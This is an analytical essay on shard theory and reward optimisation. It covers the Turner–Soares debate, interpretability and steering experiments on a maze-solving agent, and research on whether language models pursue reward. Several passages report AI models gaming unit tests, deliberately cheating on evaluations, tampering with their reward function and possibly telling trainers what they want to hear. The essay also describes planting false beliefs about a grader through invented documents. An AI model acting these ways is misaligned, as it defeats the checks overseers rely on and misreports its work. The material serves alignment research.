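Soares's remaining complaint was that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked for an AI that definitely maximises diamonds, in the hope that a solution would teach people how to aim a mind at any target. Turner had already said in a footnote that he wasn't trying to build a maximiser, which he considered "anti-natural". He told Soares that he was not offering an impressive new alignment technique and was "instead proposing that we don't need one". They disagreed about which problem was worth solving, and Turner's story can't be faulted for not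 solving a problem he had set aside. If the story worked even partly, it would be evidence against the view that nobody knows how to point an AI at anything in the real world.

### Whether shards survive reflection

Filan (2023) introduced the interview with Pope by asking whether superhuman AI would look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". In Turner's diamond story, the AI starts with a mishmash of desires and ends up close to coherent optimization. Turner and Soares therefore both expected a capable AI to make its values more coherent, but they disagreed about which values would remain.

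Soares argued that the result is sensitive to how the AI settles its internal conflicts. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or to care less about those nearby. The stronger feeling also does not always win. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease.

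Turner replied that an AI that mostly cares about diamonds would judge any proposed utility function by its consequences, and would reject one that led to few diamonds. He thought the mockery example was understandable too, because the enjoyment of mockery conflicts with other strong values, such as kindness, that are active when the person reflects, and it loses to them. A diamond-shard would compete with other shards for materials and energy, but the shards could trade.

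This reply works only if the diamond-shard is strong when the AI reflects, which its strength in a maze does not guarantee. Another commenter expected the final utility function to come mostly from whichever shards were closest to the AI's reflective thinking, such as one for doing science or seeking power. As a comparison, the commenter felt an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it but would not base a philosophy on that urge.

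The earlier formula for bids illustrates the worry. Suppose the diamond-shard has an activation of 5 in mazes and 0.5 when the AI thinks about its own values, while a curiosity-shard has an activation of 1 in both. Each gives a score of 1 to a future devoted to its own goal and 0 to a future devoted to the other's. The diamond-shard wins every maze by 5 to 1. Observers who watched only the mazes would have no warning that it loses by 1 to 0.5 when the AI thinks about its own values, the one occasion that decides the outcome.

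Someone else in the discussion proposed treating reflection like any other context and rewarding the AI when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. That would fit the theory well, but the trainers would have to know what the AI had actually concluded, and by this stage it might understand training well enough to tell them what they wanted to hear. A participant who favoured running many such experiments likewise warned that the agents that looked better might only be better liars.

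Humans offer some evidence about whether values survive as ability grows, but commenters interpreted it in opposite ways. One pointed out that people still have children, although evolution gave them separate drives rather than a single desire to spread their genes. Another answered that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children, often because contraception and new ways to spend money let them satisfy those drives more directly. Both are right about the facts. The drives have survived quite well while the outcome that evolution selected for has not, so the survival of the drives should not much reassure a developer who cares about the outcome.

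Wei Dai pressed Turner on the same subject in a separate exchange. He asked whether an agent made of shards would eventually become an expected utility maximiser, which gives every outcome o a utility U(o) and picks the plan p with the highest value of

Σo P(o | p) · U(o)

where P(o | p) is the probability that the plan leads to that outcome. Turner agreed that many such agents would end up this way, but regarded it as a mild claim. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds would adopt a utility function as a tool for getting more of both. It would not choose one that filled the universe with tiny dog-like objects, if it could foresee this, because the shards doing the choosing would hate the result.

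Wei Dai was not reassured. He said the shards might be too foolish to choose well, or competition might force them to become maximisers before they were ready. They might also choose a function that suited the AI but was terrible for people. Turner's argument gives a reason to expect that an agent will try to protect the values it has when it reflects, but this would not protect people if those values were wrong to begin with.

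Ngo thought shard theorists were so keen to reject the idea of a rational maximiser that they neglected the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from shards. The original essay had compared most shards to bacteria or thermostats in how much they optimise. Ngo wanted an account of a spectrum from heuristics to agents, in which simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals more and more systematically. His example was someone whose scattered habits of caring about other people develop into utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall.

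Turner replied that he had once written about this in some detail, and cited the diamond story. But a values handshake is a bargain between shards that already have definite goals and can foresee the consequences. In Ngo's example, a principle that began as a summary of several habits takes over from them, so a new utilitarian may override the habits that made the principle attractive, such as loyalty to friends. Turner's account explains why shards might accept a compromise, but doesn't settle whether they could recognise such a principle before it displaced them.

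The argument has carried over to language models. In the forum discussion about chain-of-thought agents, which write out their reasoning, one participant said shard theory describes fairly well how current models make decisions, but called it "dangerously incomplete". The participant expected models to turn into maximisers by default as they become more intelligent and reflective, so that the theory fails just when alignment matters most. The participant based this mainly on reasoning about how minds become more coherent, and cited no measurements of a model that had changed in this way.

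Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a different account of where an assistant's dispositions come from. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that is right, much of the assistant's character already exists in the pretraining text and isn't built up through individual rewards. Rewarding a model for one trait should then also shift other traits that tend to accompany it in human writing. Shard theory could describe this shift afterwards, but the character would explain why those particular traits changed together.

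### Whether trainers can predict the values they produce

Chan's December 2022 appraisal was friendlier than Soares's. He praised the project's ambition, agreed that reward is not always what an agent optimises, and wanted more detailed models of what happens inside agents. He wasn't convinced that shards were the right unit for those models.

He also questioned how much an agent's values depend on the path of its training. Early accidents can matter, but he expected training on many tasks to remove odd values that reduced the agent's reward, unless the agent was hiding them. A commenter on the diamond story raised a related doubt about very large networks. Each update changes such a network only slightly and strengthens every part that contributed to success, so the commenter suspected that large networks keep many competing explanations of their rewards at once. Turner's story requires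 an early diamond-shard to crowd out its competitors, which would not happen in that case.

Chan's evidence against easy control came from small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. These networks solve the problem by combining waves of particular frequencies. A small transformer, the design behind most language models, used three to five frequencies, while a simpler kind of network used up to fifty. Even four transformers with the same design and data used different frequencies when they started from different random numbers. Chan reasoned that if trainers can't predict such a detail in a tiny network, they will struggle to choose the values of a large one by adjusting its rewards.

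The comparison is suggestive but loose, because all these networks were learning the same sums, and two agents might likewise want the same thing while computing it differently. Still, the networks show that different training runs can produce different mechanisms behind similar behaviour, so it is risky to infer an agent's shards from behaviour alone.

*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, from January 2023, reached a verdict close to Chan's. It classed shard theory as a theory of human values and a way of thinking about alignment, but not yet as a theory of how trained agents form values, because shard theory made too few concrete, formal predictions about them. Chan urged Turner's team to write down a formal model, even a toy one, and to engage more with psychology and genetics. He also suggested looking for shards inside small agents trained by reinforcement learning, such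 as those that other researchers had already found pursuing the wrong goal in mazes.

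## Whether small trained agents hold several contextual goals

Chan suggested looking for shards inside a maze agent that pursued the wrong goal. Turner and several collaborators then did much the same in early 2023, when they analyzed the internals of one of those agents. Turner said he proposed the project to make the theory more precise.

### The agent and its mazes

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by running small filters over every part of it. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and moves the mouse up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place. It has no memory of earlier steps.

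The mouse always starts at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese ends the run and earns the only reward, which is 10. The original researchers trained the network with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated mazes up to 25 squares wide. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares.

During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. By the end, the mouse reached it in nearly every maze. In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse went to the cheese in some mazes, but in others it headed for the top right instead. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and still went to the corner.

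### What the team expected

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast the results before he published them. He wrote that each team member had recorded predictions during the project to guard against hindsight bias. He committed to publishing the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, and promised to post the team's own predictions in a later retrospective.

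That retrospective does not seem to have appeared. The project's collection on the Alignment Forum, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, consists of the forecasting questions, the main results, a post on steering the mouse to the corner and a statistical analysis. So we don't know what Ulisse Mini or Peli Grietzer expected, and we can't score the team's predictions. This is a pity, because Turner said that judging how much shard theory had helped would come down to looking at his recorded predictions and reasoning.

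Before seeing any test runs, Turner predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right block and look for cheese more strongly once it was there, because that was where training had reinforced cheese-seeking. This was broadly right. Another researcher complained that Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them, which made it hard to tell whether his claims conflicted with anyone else's. Turner answered that the intuitions behind the forecast were informal but that people could still grade the forecast.

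He also predicted that the straight-line distance between the mouse and the cheese would affect the mouse's choice, even after controlling for the number of steps between them. Testing this was the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began. Another prediction concerned the mouse's distance from the corner. The effect initially went in the opposite direction from the prediction, and later analysis suggested that it was a statistical artefact.

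Five readers gave probabilities for what sort of goals the network would turn out to have:

| Reader | One goal that it plans for | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had talked to the team about the results | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Expected several algorithms at once | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| Expected filters that push and pull the mouse | 10% | 60% | 30% |
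| Expected a direct route to the corner | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Had studied a network for another game | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Four of the five already doubted that the network had a single goal, so the finding that it doesn't have one does little to distinguish shard theory from ordinary intuitions about neural networks. Only one thought several contextual goals were the most likely answer. It is hard to say who was right, because nobody had defined the difference between several contextual goals and something weirder.

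TurnTrout also asked how likely the team was to conclude that the network combined a part that pursues cheese with a part that pursues the corner. Most answers fell between 60% and 85%. One reader declined to give a number and wrote "conclude what you want". This objection is fair because a team that hopes to find two parts can make the forecast come true by how it words its conclusion.

### When the mouse goes for the cheese

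To find out what the choice depends on, the team ran the mouse through 10,000 random mazes. They excluded mazes where the cheese was in the top-right block, and mazes where the mouse never had to choose because the cheese was on the way to the corner. Each of the remaining 5,239 mazes has a "decision square" where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. There is no matching figure for the corner, and it can't be inferred from the other 28.6%, because in some mazes the mouse reached neither. In one of the mazes the team studied most, the mouse settled well below the top-right block. Turner's team had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and admitted that they had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. They came to think the agent's goals were richer than those two.

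Mini and colleagues then tried to predict the choice from three distances. They used logistic regression, which fits a formula of the same shape as the one for the toy robot:

P(cheese) = sigmoid(1.355 − 1.405·A − 0.577·B − 0.516·C)

Here A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, B is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and C is the straight-line distance between them. All three signs are negative, so the mouse is less likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances is greater.

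The size of the numbers implies that the distances are in rescaled units. If they are measured in standard deviations from the average, the formula gives a 79% chance that the agent reaches the cheese in an average maze, and 49% if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. But the paper cautions against relying on the sizes of the numbers, which are less trustworthy than their signs.

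The formula predicts the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances eliminates a little over a third of the errors.

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, and accuracy drops to 75.9% without it. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, while in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start. Turner's account of reinforcement predicts this, since the mouse had earned reward only for approaching cheese near the corner. But a reader who claimed no knowledge of how the network worked gave this effect a 90% probability in advance, and several others expected something similar. Anyone who thinks networks do best in situations like their training would probably have guessed it.

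The straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese is the more distinctive test. The mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that wanted cheese and disliked delay would consider only the number of steps. If the straight-line distance also affects the mouse's choice, the mouse is responding partly to how close the cheese looks.

The evidence for the effect of straight-line distance is weak. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), so their influences are hard to separate. Dropping straight-line distance from the formula lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. When Peli Grietzer repeated the analysis on a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not lower accuracy at all. He concluded that the evidence was strong for the other two influences and only weak for this one. Turner came to think that the first write-up should not have made it a headline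 result.

Results are similar across thirteen networks trained with different cheese regions, including a fresh sample from the 5×5 network. The two stronger influences have the expected sign in all thirteen. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square has the expected sign in nine, is absent in three and has the opposite sign in one. The later paper nevertheless states in its main text that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese, and puts most of its caveats in an appendix. Turner's most distinctive forecast about behaviour may be correct, but the data give it little support.

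The number of steps has better support because the team tested it directly. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The mouse then became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

A convolutional network holds its intermediate results in grids of numbers called channels. About halfway through, this one has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, for a total of 32,768 numbers (activations). Grietzer noticed that channel 55 has positive numbers where the cheese is and mostly negative numbers elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They found eleven channels by eye that behave this way.

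A channel could track the cheese without affecting the mouse, so the team tested this by replacing the eleven channels' activations with ones from a different maze and letting the network finish its calculation. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should mislead the mouse when it is not.

Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place and 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry other information.

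The effect is much smaller when averaged over every square of a maze. Swapping in activations from mazes with the cheese elsewhere changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26%, compared with 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. For eleven other random channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. Turner would have expected a larger effect if the team's account of the channels were entirely right, but averaging over all squares can hide a large change at the few where the mouse has to choose.

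### Steering the mouse

If the network uses channel 55 to locate the cheese, a false activation there should send the mouse to the wrong place. The team set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, about nine times the value that cheese normally produces, and changed nothing else. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the location that activation corresponded to. Turner had a hunch that this would work, but in his excitement he forgot to record a forecast first.

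None of the five readers in the table had given better than even odds that the team could easily send the mouse to a range of places, in at least three-quarters of mazes, by editing 0.01% of the activations or fewer. The edit changed one activation out of 32,768, or about 0.003%. This was an impressive result, but the edit often failed, and nobody measured it against those criteria.

To measure how well it worked, Mini and colleagues took the direct route from the start to a target square and multiplied together the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₜ that the mouse makes the right move at each of its t steps. They then took the t-th root, so that long routes would not score lower just for being long:

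score = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ)^(1/t)

Editing channel 55 alone gave a score of 0.647, averaged over every open square in 13×13 mazes with the cheese removed, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These scores are averages per step, so the chance of the mouse walking straight to a distant target is much lower. A mouse with a 0.695 chance of making each of ten moves correctly does so only about 3% of the time, though it may still reach the target after some wrong turns.

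The average also covers targets with very different success rates. The edits worked well for squares on or near the route from the start to the top-right corner, and much less well for squares far from it. They also worked less well overall in larger mazes. When a reader asked about the other corners of the largest mazes, Turner guessed that the team could get the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but he had not calculated the rates. The reader had given a 75% chance that the team would not reach a one-in-three success rate for those corners. If Turner's guess was right, the team would reach that rate for the top left but not for the bottom right.

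Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network that the team did not find must also respond to cheese.

They had more success in making the mouse ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. The difference is the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector at every step of the mouse's journey:

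new activations = activations − (activations at the start with cheese − activations at the start without cheese)

At the mouse's starting position, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Once the mouse had moved, the result could have disrupted the rest of the network, but it mostly didn't. Over 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse turned towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent.

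Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. If the vector had represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should have made the mouse want cheese more. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at that position, and that adding it does little because the network already detects the cheese clearly. In all but a few of the mazes the researchers checked, subtracting the vector had much the same effect as removing the cheese.

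The team also made a corner vector from the difference between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the same maze without one. Adding it drew the mouse farther into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. The team was surprised that adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

Turner recorded his odds that this sort of editing would work on agents that play Atari games. He began at 50%, dropped to 30% on 4 March 2023 after a few other vectors failed on the maze agent, and rose to 80% five days later after further results. He gave similar odds for language models, where the method stayed in use longer.

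### Whether the experiments found goals

The experiments showed where the network stores the position of the cheese. A reader asked why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only be the network's belief about where the cheese is. Telling a dog that its ball is behind the sofa changes where the dog goes, but not what it wants.

Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network's calculation draws the mouse to a place that normally has cheese, so changing the place counts as changing the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually reduce to steps that don't look like motivation. That is true, but the reader's distinction still matters for control, because someone who can edit only an agent's beliefs has to keep deceiving it. The reader doubted that this would work on an agent that makes complicated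 plans, and Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not scale.

The main evidence for several goals is how the mouse behaves. Turner argued that the usual description, that the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, can't be right. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 block, so a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often have missed it. This mouse got the cheese nearly every time, so it must have learned something about cheese as well as the corner. The usual description does fit a similar network trained with the cheese always in the top-right square, because going to that square earned full reward.

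This shows that the network didn't learn only to go to the corner. It doesn't rule out a single strategy with two stages, such as "go to the top-right block, then go to the cheese", which would also have earned full reward in training. The test runs are evidence against a strict version of that strategy, because the mouse often went to cheese that was far from the block. One reader had predicted a looser version, in which the mouse generally goes right but goes to the cheese when it is close. This could equally be described as two goals or as one rule with a condition.

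The mathematics has the same ambiguity. Suppose the mouse has a cheese-shard with score z₁ and a corner-shard with score z₂, and that they compete as in Chan's model. Then

P(cheese) = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)) = sigmoid(z₁ − z₂)

The team's regression has this form, with the three distances determining z₁ − z₂, so it is consistent with two competing shards. But it estimates only the difference between the scores, and a network that computed this difference directly, without separate shards, would make the same choices. To distinguish the two possibilities, somebody would have to find both scores inside the network and change one without the other. The cheese vector and the corner vector are a first step, but each works in only one direction.

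Turner also used the result to argue against the view that training selects first for reward and that a network's built-in tendencies only break ties. He wrote that if this were right, training should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese. But a mouse that seeks cheese only near the corner earns as much reward in training as one that seeks it everywhere, so reward alone gives no reason to expect the second kind. Another commenter doubted that anyone holds the view Turner criticised, because it implies that networks should simply memorise their training data.

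Peli Grietzer took more seriously the possibility that the mouse might have a single set of values. He considered a mouse that gains a little at every step for being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, prefers to have things sooner, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the run. Such a mouse would be more willing to go for cheese that is close by or close to the corner, as the trained mouse is. Grietzer doubted that this model would match the details but thought it deserved "a fair shot". He suspected that describing the network as a coalition of parts would be simpler, and left the comparison for later.

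### Whether a stronger agent would behave the same way

A commenter on Grietzer's analysis objected instead that the network was too weak to provide much evidence about smarter agents. The commenter saw the mouse's mixed behaviour as just imperfect generalisation, and expected that as agents improve, describing them as pursuing one goal would become both simpler and more accurate than describing their shards, by the time they reach human ability or earlier.

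Turner thought the network was strong enough for its task. It got the cheese in nearly every training maze, and so did a smaller network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Mini had trained new networks of the same design and found that they behaved similarly. But Turner also said that search, the step-by-step exploration of possible routes, is very awkward for this kind of network. That supports the commenter, because if the design makes it hard to plan a route to a single goal, we can learn little from the absence of such planning about agents that can do it easily.

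The commenter proposed using the same mazes to test DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a model of its world and uses that model to train its policy. The commenter offered to bet at even odds that DreamerV3 would reach the cheese more than 90% of the time when the cheese could be anywhere, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. He offered to read up on the method and name odds, but the exchange ended without an agreed bet or an experiment.

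A success rate above 90% would have counted against Turner's expectations about this kind of agent and suggested that better learning methods can remove the mixture of goals. It would not have shown that the original network had only one goal. Turner thought the outcome would matter little for language models, because their developers mostly used PPO or similar methods and improved the models by adding data and parameters.

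Turner and the commenter also discussed changing the training instead of the agent. The commenter predicted that a network trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 block would reach it more than 95% of the time in the test. Turner looked up the original researchers' results and congratulated the commenter on the prediction, though he had found a few videos in which a mouse trained this way still went elsewhere. The commenter then suggested scattering the training cheese over 25 random squares throughout the maze, and Turner agreed that this might well produce something closer to an agent that wants cheese wherever it is.

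That makes the mixture of goals look like a result of narrow training, an explanation both sides could accept. Under shard theory, training with cheese in more places should produce a goal that is active in more places. The commenter worried that the interesting behaviour appears only when the agent often misses the cheese, and would vanish with slightly better training.

The reader who put 80% on a single goal had been studying another small agent, a network that plays Heist. In this game, the player has to collect keys and open locks to reach a gem. The reader told TurnTrout in a reply that the network breaks its goal into smaller targets. This is weak evidence for several contextual goals, because a planner with one final aim would also fetch the keys first. The evidence would be stronger if the network kept collecting keys when they served no purpose.

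The commenter's last question was harder for shard theory. The commenter asked where a mouse would end up if the cheese in training was sometimes in the top-right corner and sometimes in the bottom-right, and the trained mouse then failed to go to cheese somewhere else. Turner's first guess was far to the right, either high or low. He did not know whether the mouse would have learned one tendency to go right, separate tendencies for the two corners, or something else, though he leaned towards the first. So even for an agent this small, with a simple reward schedule, he could not confidently predict which shards would form.

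## Whether trained language models come to pursue reward

The maze mouse had no apparent way to think about reward and could get it only by reaching the cheese. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a lot of text about reward, and by 2025 they were cheating on programming tasks so often that people asked Turner whether *Reward is not the optimization target* had been wrong. He nearly agreed and drafted a post conceding that some of the essay's predictions had failed, but he felt uneasy about it and eventually decided that the essay wasn't about this kind of cheating. In the post he published in late 2025, he defends the essay's main claims, withdraws one of its arguments and makes a new forecast.

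### Cheating on a task and wanting reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the term "reward hacking" in 2016 for two kinds of behaviour that Turner wanted to distinguish. In reward optimization, an AI tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest number the computer can store. In specification gaming, it scores well through a solution nobody intended. The usual example is a model that is asked to write a working function but hardcodes the answers that the unit tests (short programs that check the code) expect. Turner thought nearly all the cheating people had observed was specification gaming. He called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, the worst corner-cutter of the deployed language models he had used, but he did not think it was pursuing reward itself.

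The terminology makes the distinction between specification gaming and reward tampering easy to miss. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" for reward hacking. A reader who treats them as synonyms will count every case of a model hardcoding answers to unit tests as evidence against Turner's claim.

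A model may also cheat without ever having been rewarded for cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* gives the example of models that learned to cheat from documents about reward hacking, and mentions a suspicion that correctly rewarding persistence in training can produce a model that cheats when honest attempts fail. Conversely, a model that learns to flatter people because they rate flattery highly is exploiting a flawed reward without cheating on any task. So we cannot tell from a model's cheating what its training rewarded, let alone whether it wants reward.

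One LessWrong reviewer praised the 2022 essay, retracted the review, and then restored it with a clarification. The reviewer still agreed that it is not true by definition that agents pursue reward, but thought that various forms of reward-seeking were very likely and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests was an example. The reviewer was uncertain how deep and strategic such behaviour would become.

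*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems usually found their tricks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how people or programs will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose, sometimes in several steps. Such a model is thinking about something close to reward, but it may want to pass the tests without caring about any reward that follows. Turner had made this point earlier about an OpenAI study of reasoning models. In that study, a monitor searched the models' written reasoning for references to their own training and flagged only a few hundred samples, most of them false alarms.

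Turner argued that a model might write "to get higher reward, I should do X" for several reasons. It could be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a pattern from its training text about how AIs talk. It could also want reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake. Only wanting reward for its own sake would contradict the 2022 prediction. This is a fair warning against reading too much into a transcript, but it also means that no transcript could refute the prediction, so a test has to rely on what models do when reward and the task conflict.

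### What Turner kept and what he withdrew

Turner stood by his claims that the definition of reinforcement learning does not make reward the agent's goal, and that realistic reward functions do not represent goals. He pointed out that both would hold even if training did produce a reward optimizer. He also thought the evidence so far supported his prediction about trained agents. One version of the post states without qualification that language models are not literally trying to maximise their reward signals, while another qualifies this with "as best we can tell" and notes that models sometimes say they want high reward.

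Turner withdrew his 2022 argument that agents would learn about reward too late in training for reward-seeking to become their main goal. The argument seemed to fit people, who come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model already understands reward when reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote that he had not deeply understood language models in 2022 and had been most comfortable thinking about robots that people train by pressing a reward button, like the one in his diamond story.

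The toy robot that picks up trash shows how much this changes. Suppose its weights for seeing trash and for thinking about reward start at zero as before, but pretraining has taught it to think about reward whenever it sees trash. The input is now x = (1, 1), and a reward of 1 gives

Δw = 1 · 1 · (1 − sigmoid(0)) · (1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5)

Both weights grow equally as long as the sight of trash and the thought of reward occur together. The robot's behaviour during training cannot show which of them it depends on.

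The two weights become unequal if the grader makes a mistake. Suppose it mistakes a leaf for trash, and the robot knows both that the object is a leaf and that picking it up will be rewarded. The input is x = (0, 1), so the robot picks up the leaf with probability sigmoid(0.5), or 0.62. If it does, the reward adds 0.38 to the weight for thinking about reward, which rises to 0.88 while the trash weight stays at 0.5. Lukas Finnveden had raised the same problem in 2022. There is no longer any reason to expect the weight for thinking about reward to stay at zero, but a large weight would not show that reward was the robot's ultimate aim, since the thought may only be useful for getting something else.

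Turner gave this as one of three reasons for thinking direct reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. The second was that pretrained models learn the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as smart AIs. The third was that giving a model any priorities you choose, including seeking reward, had turned out to be much easier than he expected. You could simply tell the model to prioritise reward, or you could make the habit last by including that instruction when the model generates its answers and leaving it out when you train the model on them.

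He still predicted that reinforcement learning would not "spontaneously" turn a system into a reward optimizer, and wrote two forecasting questions to make this testable. The broader question resolves yes if a credible published result shows a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without the task done and the task done without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
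- This behaviour came from standard training, and not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function, changing stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The narrower question is whether reinforcement learning alone is responsible. It resolves yes only if the broader question does and researchers also rule out the influence of stories about AI. They could do this by finding the same behaviour in a model that was never trained on text about AI, showing that the behaviour persists after stereotypes about misbehaving AIs are removed, or tracing it convincingly to training dynamics. This question matters more to the theory than to safety, because deployed models have all been trained on text about AI. No published result seems to have met the broader question's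 conditions by December 2026.

### Gwern's objection

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, thought the 2022 essay was harmful because readers took far more from it than its arguments supported. The note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradients. Gwern called these a "narrow (and largely obsolete)" class of agents that includes neither people nor language models. Gwern argued that language models are model-based even before reinforcement learning, because they have learned to imitate people who plan. Gwern concluded that reward is the optimization target for people and language models, and that this is why Claude hacks its rewards.

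Gwern also denied that the claim holds within its stated limits, using an example with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. A simple network without memory, trained by a policy gradient, learns to pull the left one. If training then stops and the levers are swapped, the network keeps pulling the left one even though it now gives no reward, because nothing in the network tracks reward.

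If the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and learns in an environment where the levers sometimes swap, it still adapts after training ends and its parameters stop changing. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing, and switches to the other. Training has produced a procedure inside the network that works out which lever gives the reward and pulls it. The training method was model-free, but the network behaves like an agent with a model of the levers.

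The example is a good objection to inferring a network's goals from its training algorithm. It also shows how an agent could come to think about reward without pretraining, by receiving reward as an input, as Wei Dai had suggested in 2022. But it cannot show that the network prefers reward to its task, because the whole task is to get reward from the levers. A simple rule, such as "change levers when the rewards stop", would produce much the same behaviour, as Gwern pointed out in a discussion of how to run the network with less computation. Testing whether the network would give up the task for reward would require giving it a way to change the record of its rewards without pulling a lever that gives reward.

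A similar disagreement arose over AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that plans its moves by searching ahead. One commenter argued that it optimises for reward because it chooses moves by their predicted chance of winning. Turner maintained that reward was still not its optimization target, "the way I'm using the term, at least". Both descriptions are defensible under different meanings of the term, since AlphaZero searches for moves likely to win but cannot consider changing how the game is scored.

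Gwern was more careful elsewhere, writing that a model-free method may learn something that optimises reward and a model-based method may learn something that does not. If that is right, limiting the essay to model-free methods does not settle whether the prediction is correct. Turner still applies his prediction to language models, so it has to be judged by how they behave.

### Whether models tamper with their reward

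Turner's main evidence was *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 study in which Anthropic tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He thought this low rate matched what the 2022 essay had predicted, especially since the reward function was obviously broken.

The study shows that tampering was rare even when the researchers encouraged it, but provides less evidence about why. A model that pursued reward might not have noticed the opportunity, or might have learned from other training that tampering is forbidden. A commenter on Turner's post also doubted that a model would often get a chance to overwrite its reward during a company's normal training. If such chances are rare, training would have little opportunity to reinforce tampering. Turner acknowledged that reward optimization also includes choosing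 ordinary actions because they bring reward. The study did not measure this, and he knew of no reliable way to test for it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a test for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The test changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how far its behaviour shifted to match. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, regardless of whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

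To change a model's beliefs, they trained it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that all presented the same false claim as true. The documents might imply, for example, that OpenAI's automatic code grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. They described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

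Changing only this one belief turned out to be uninformative. In early experiments, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, decided that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. A model that learns what the grader likes might likewise assume that users want the same thing. The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes, while another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses double quotes, then

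grader gap = R(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − R(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows the leadership, and 0 for one that ignores both. For most of their results, the researchers first converted each rate to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

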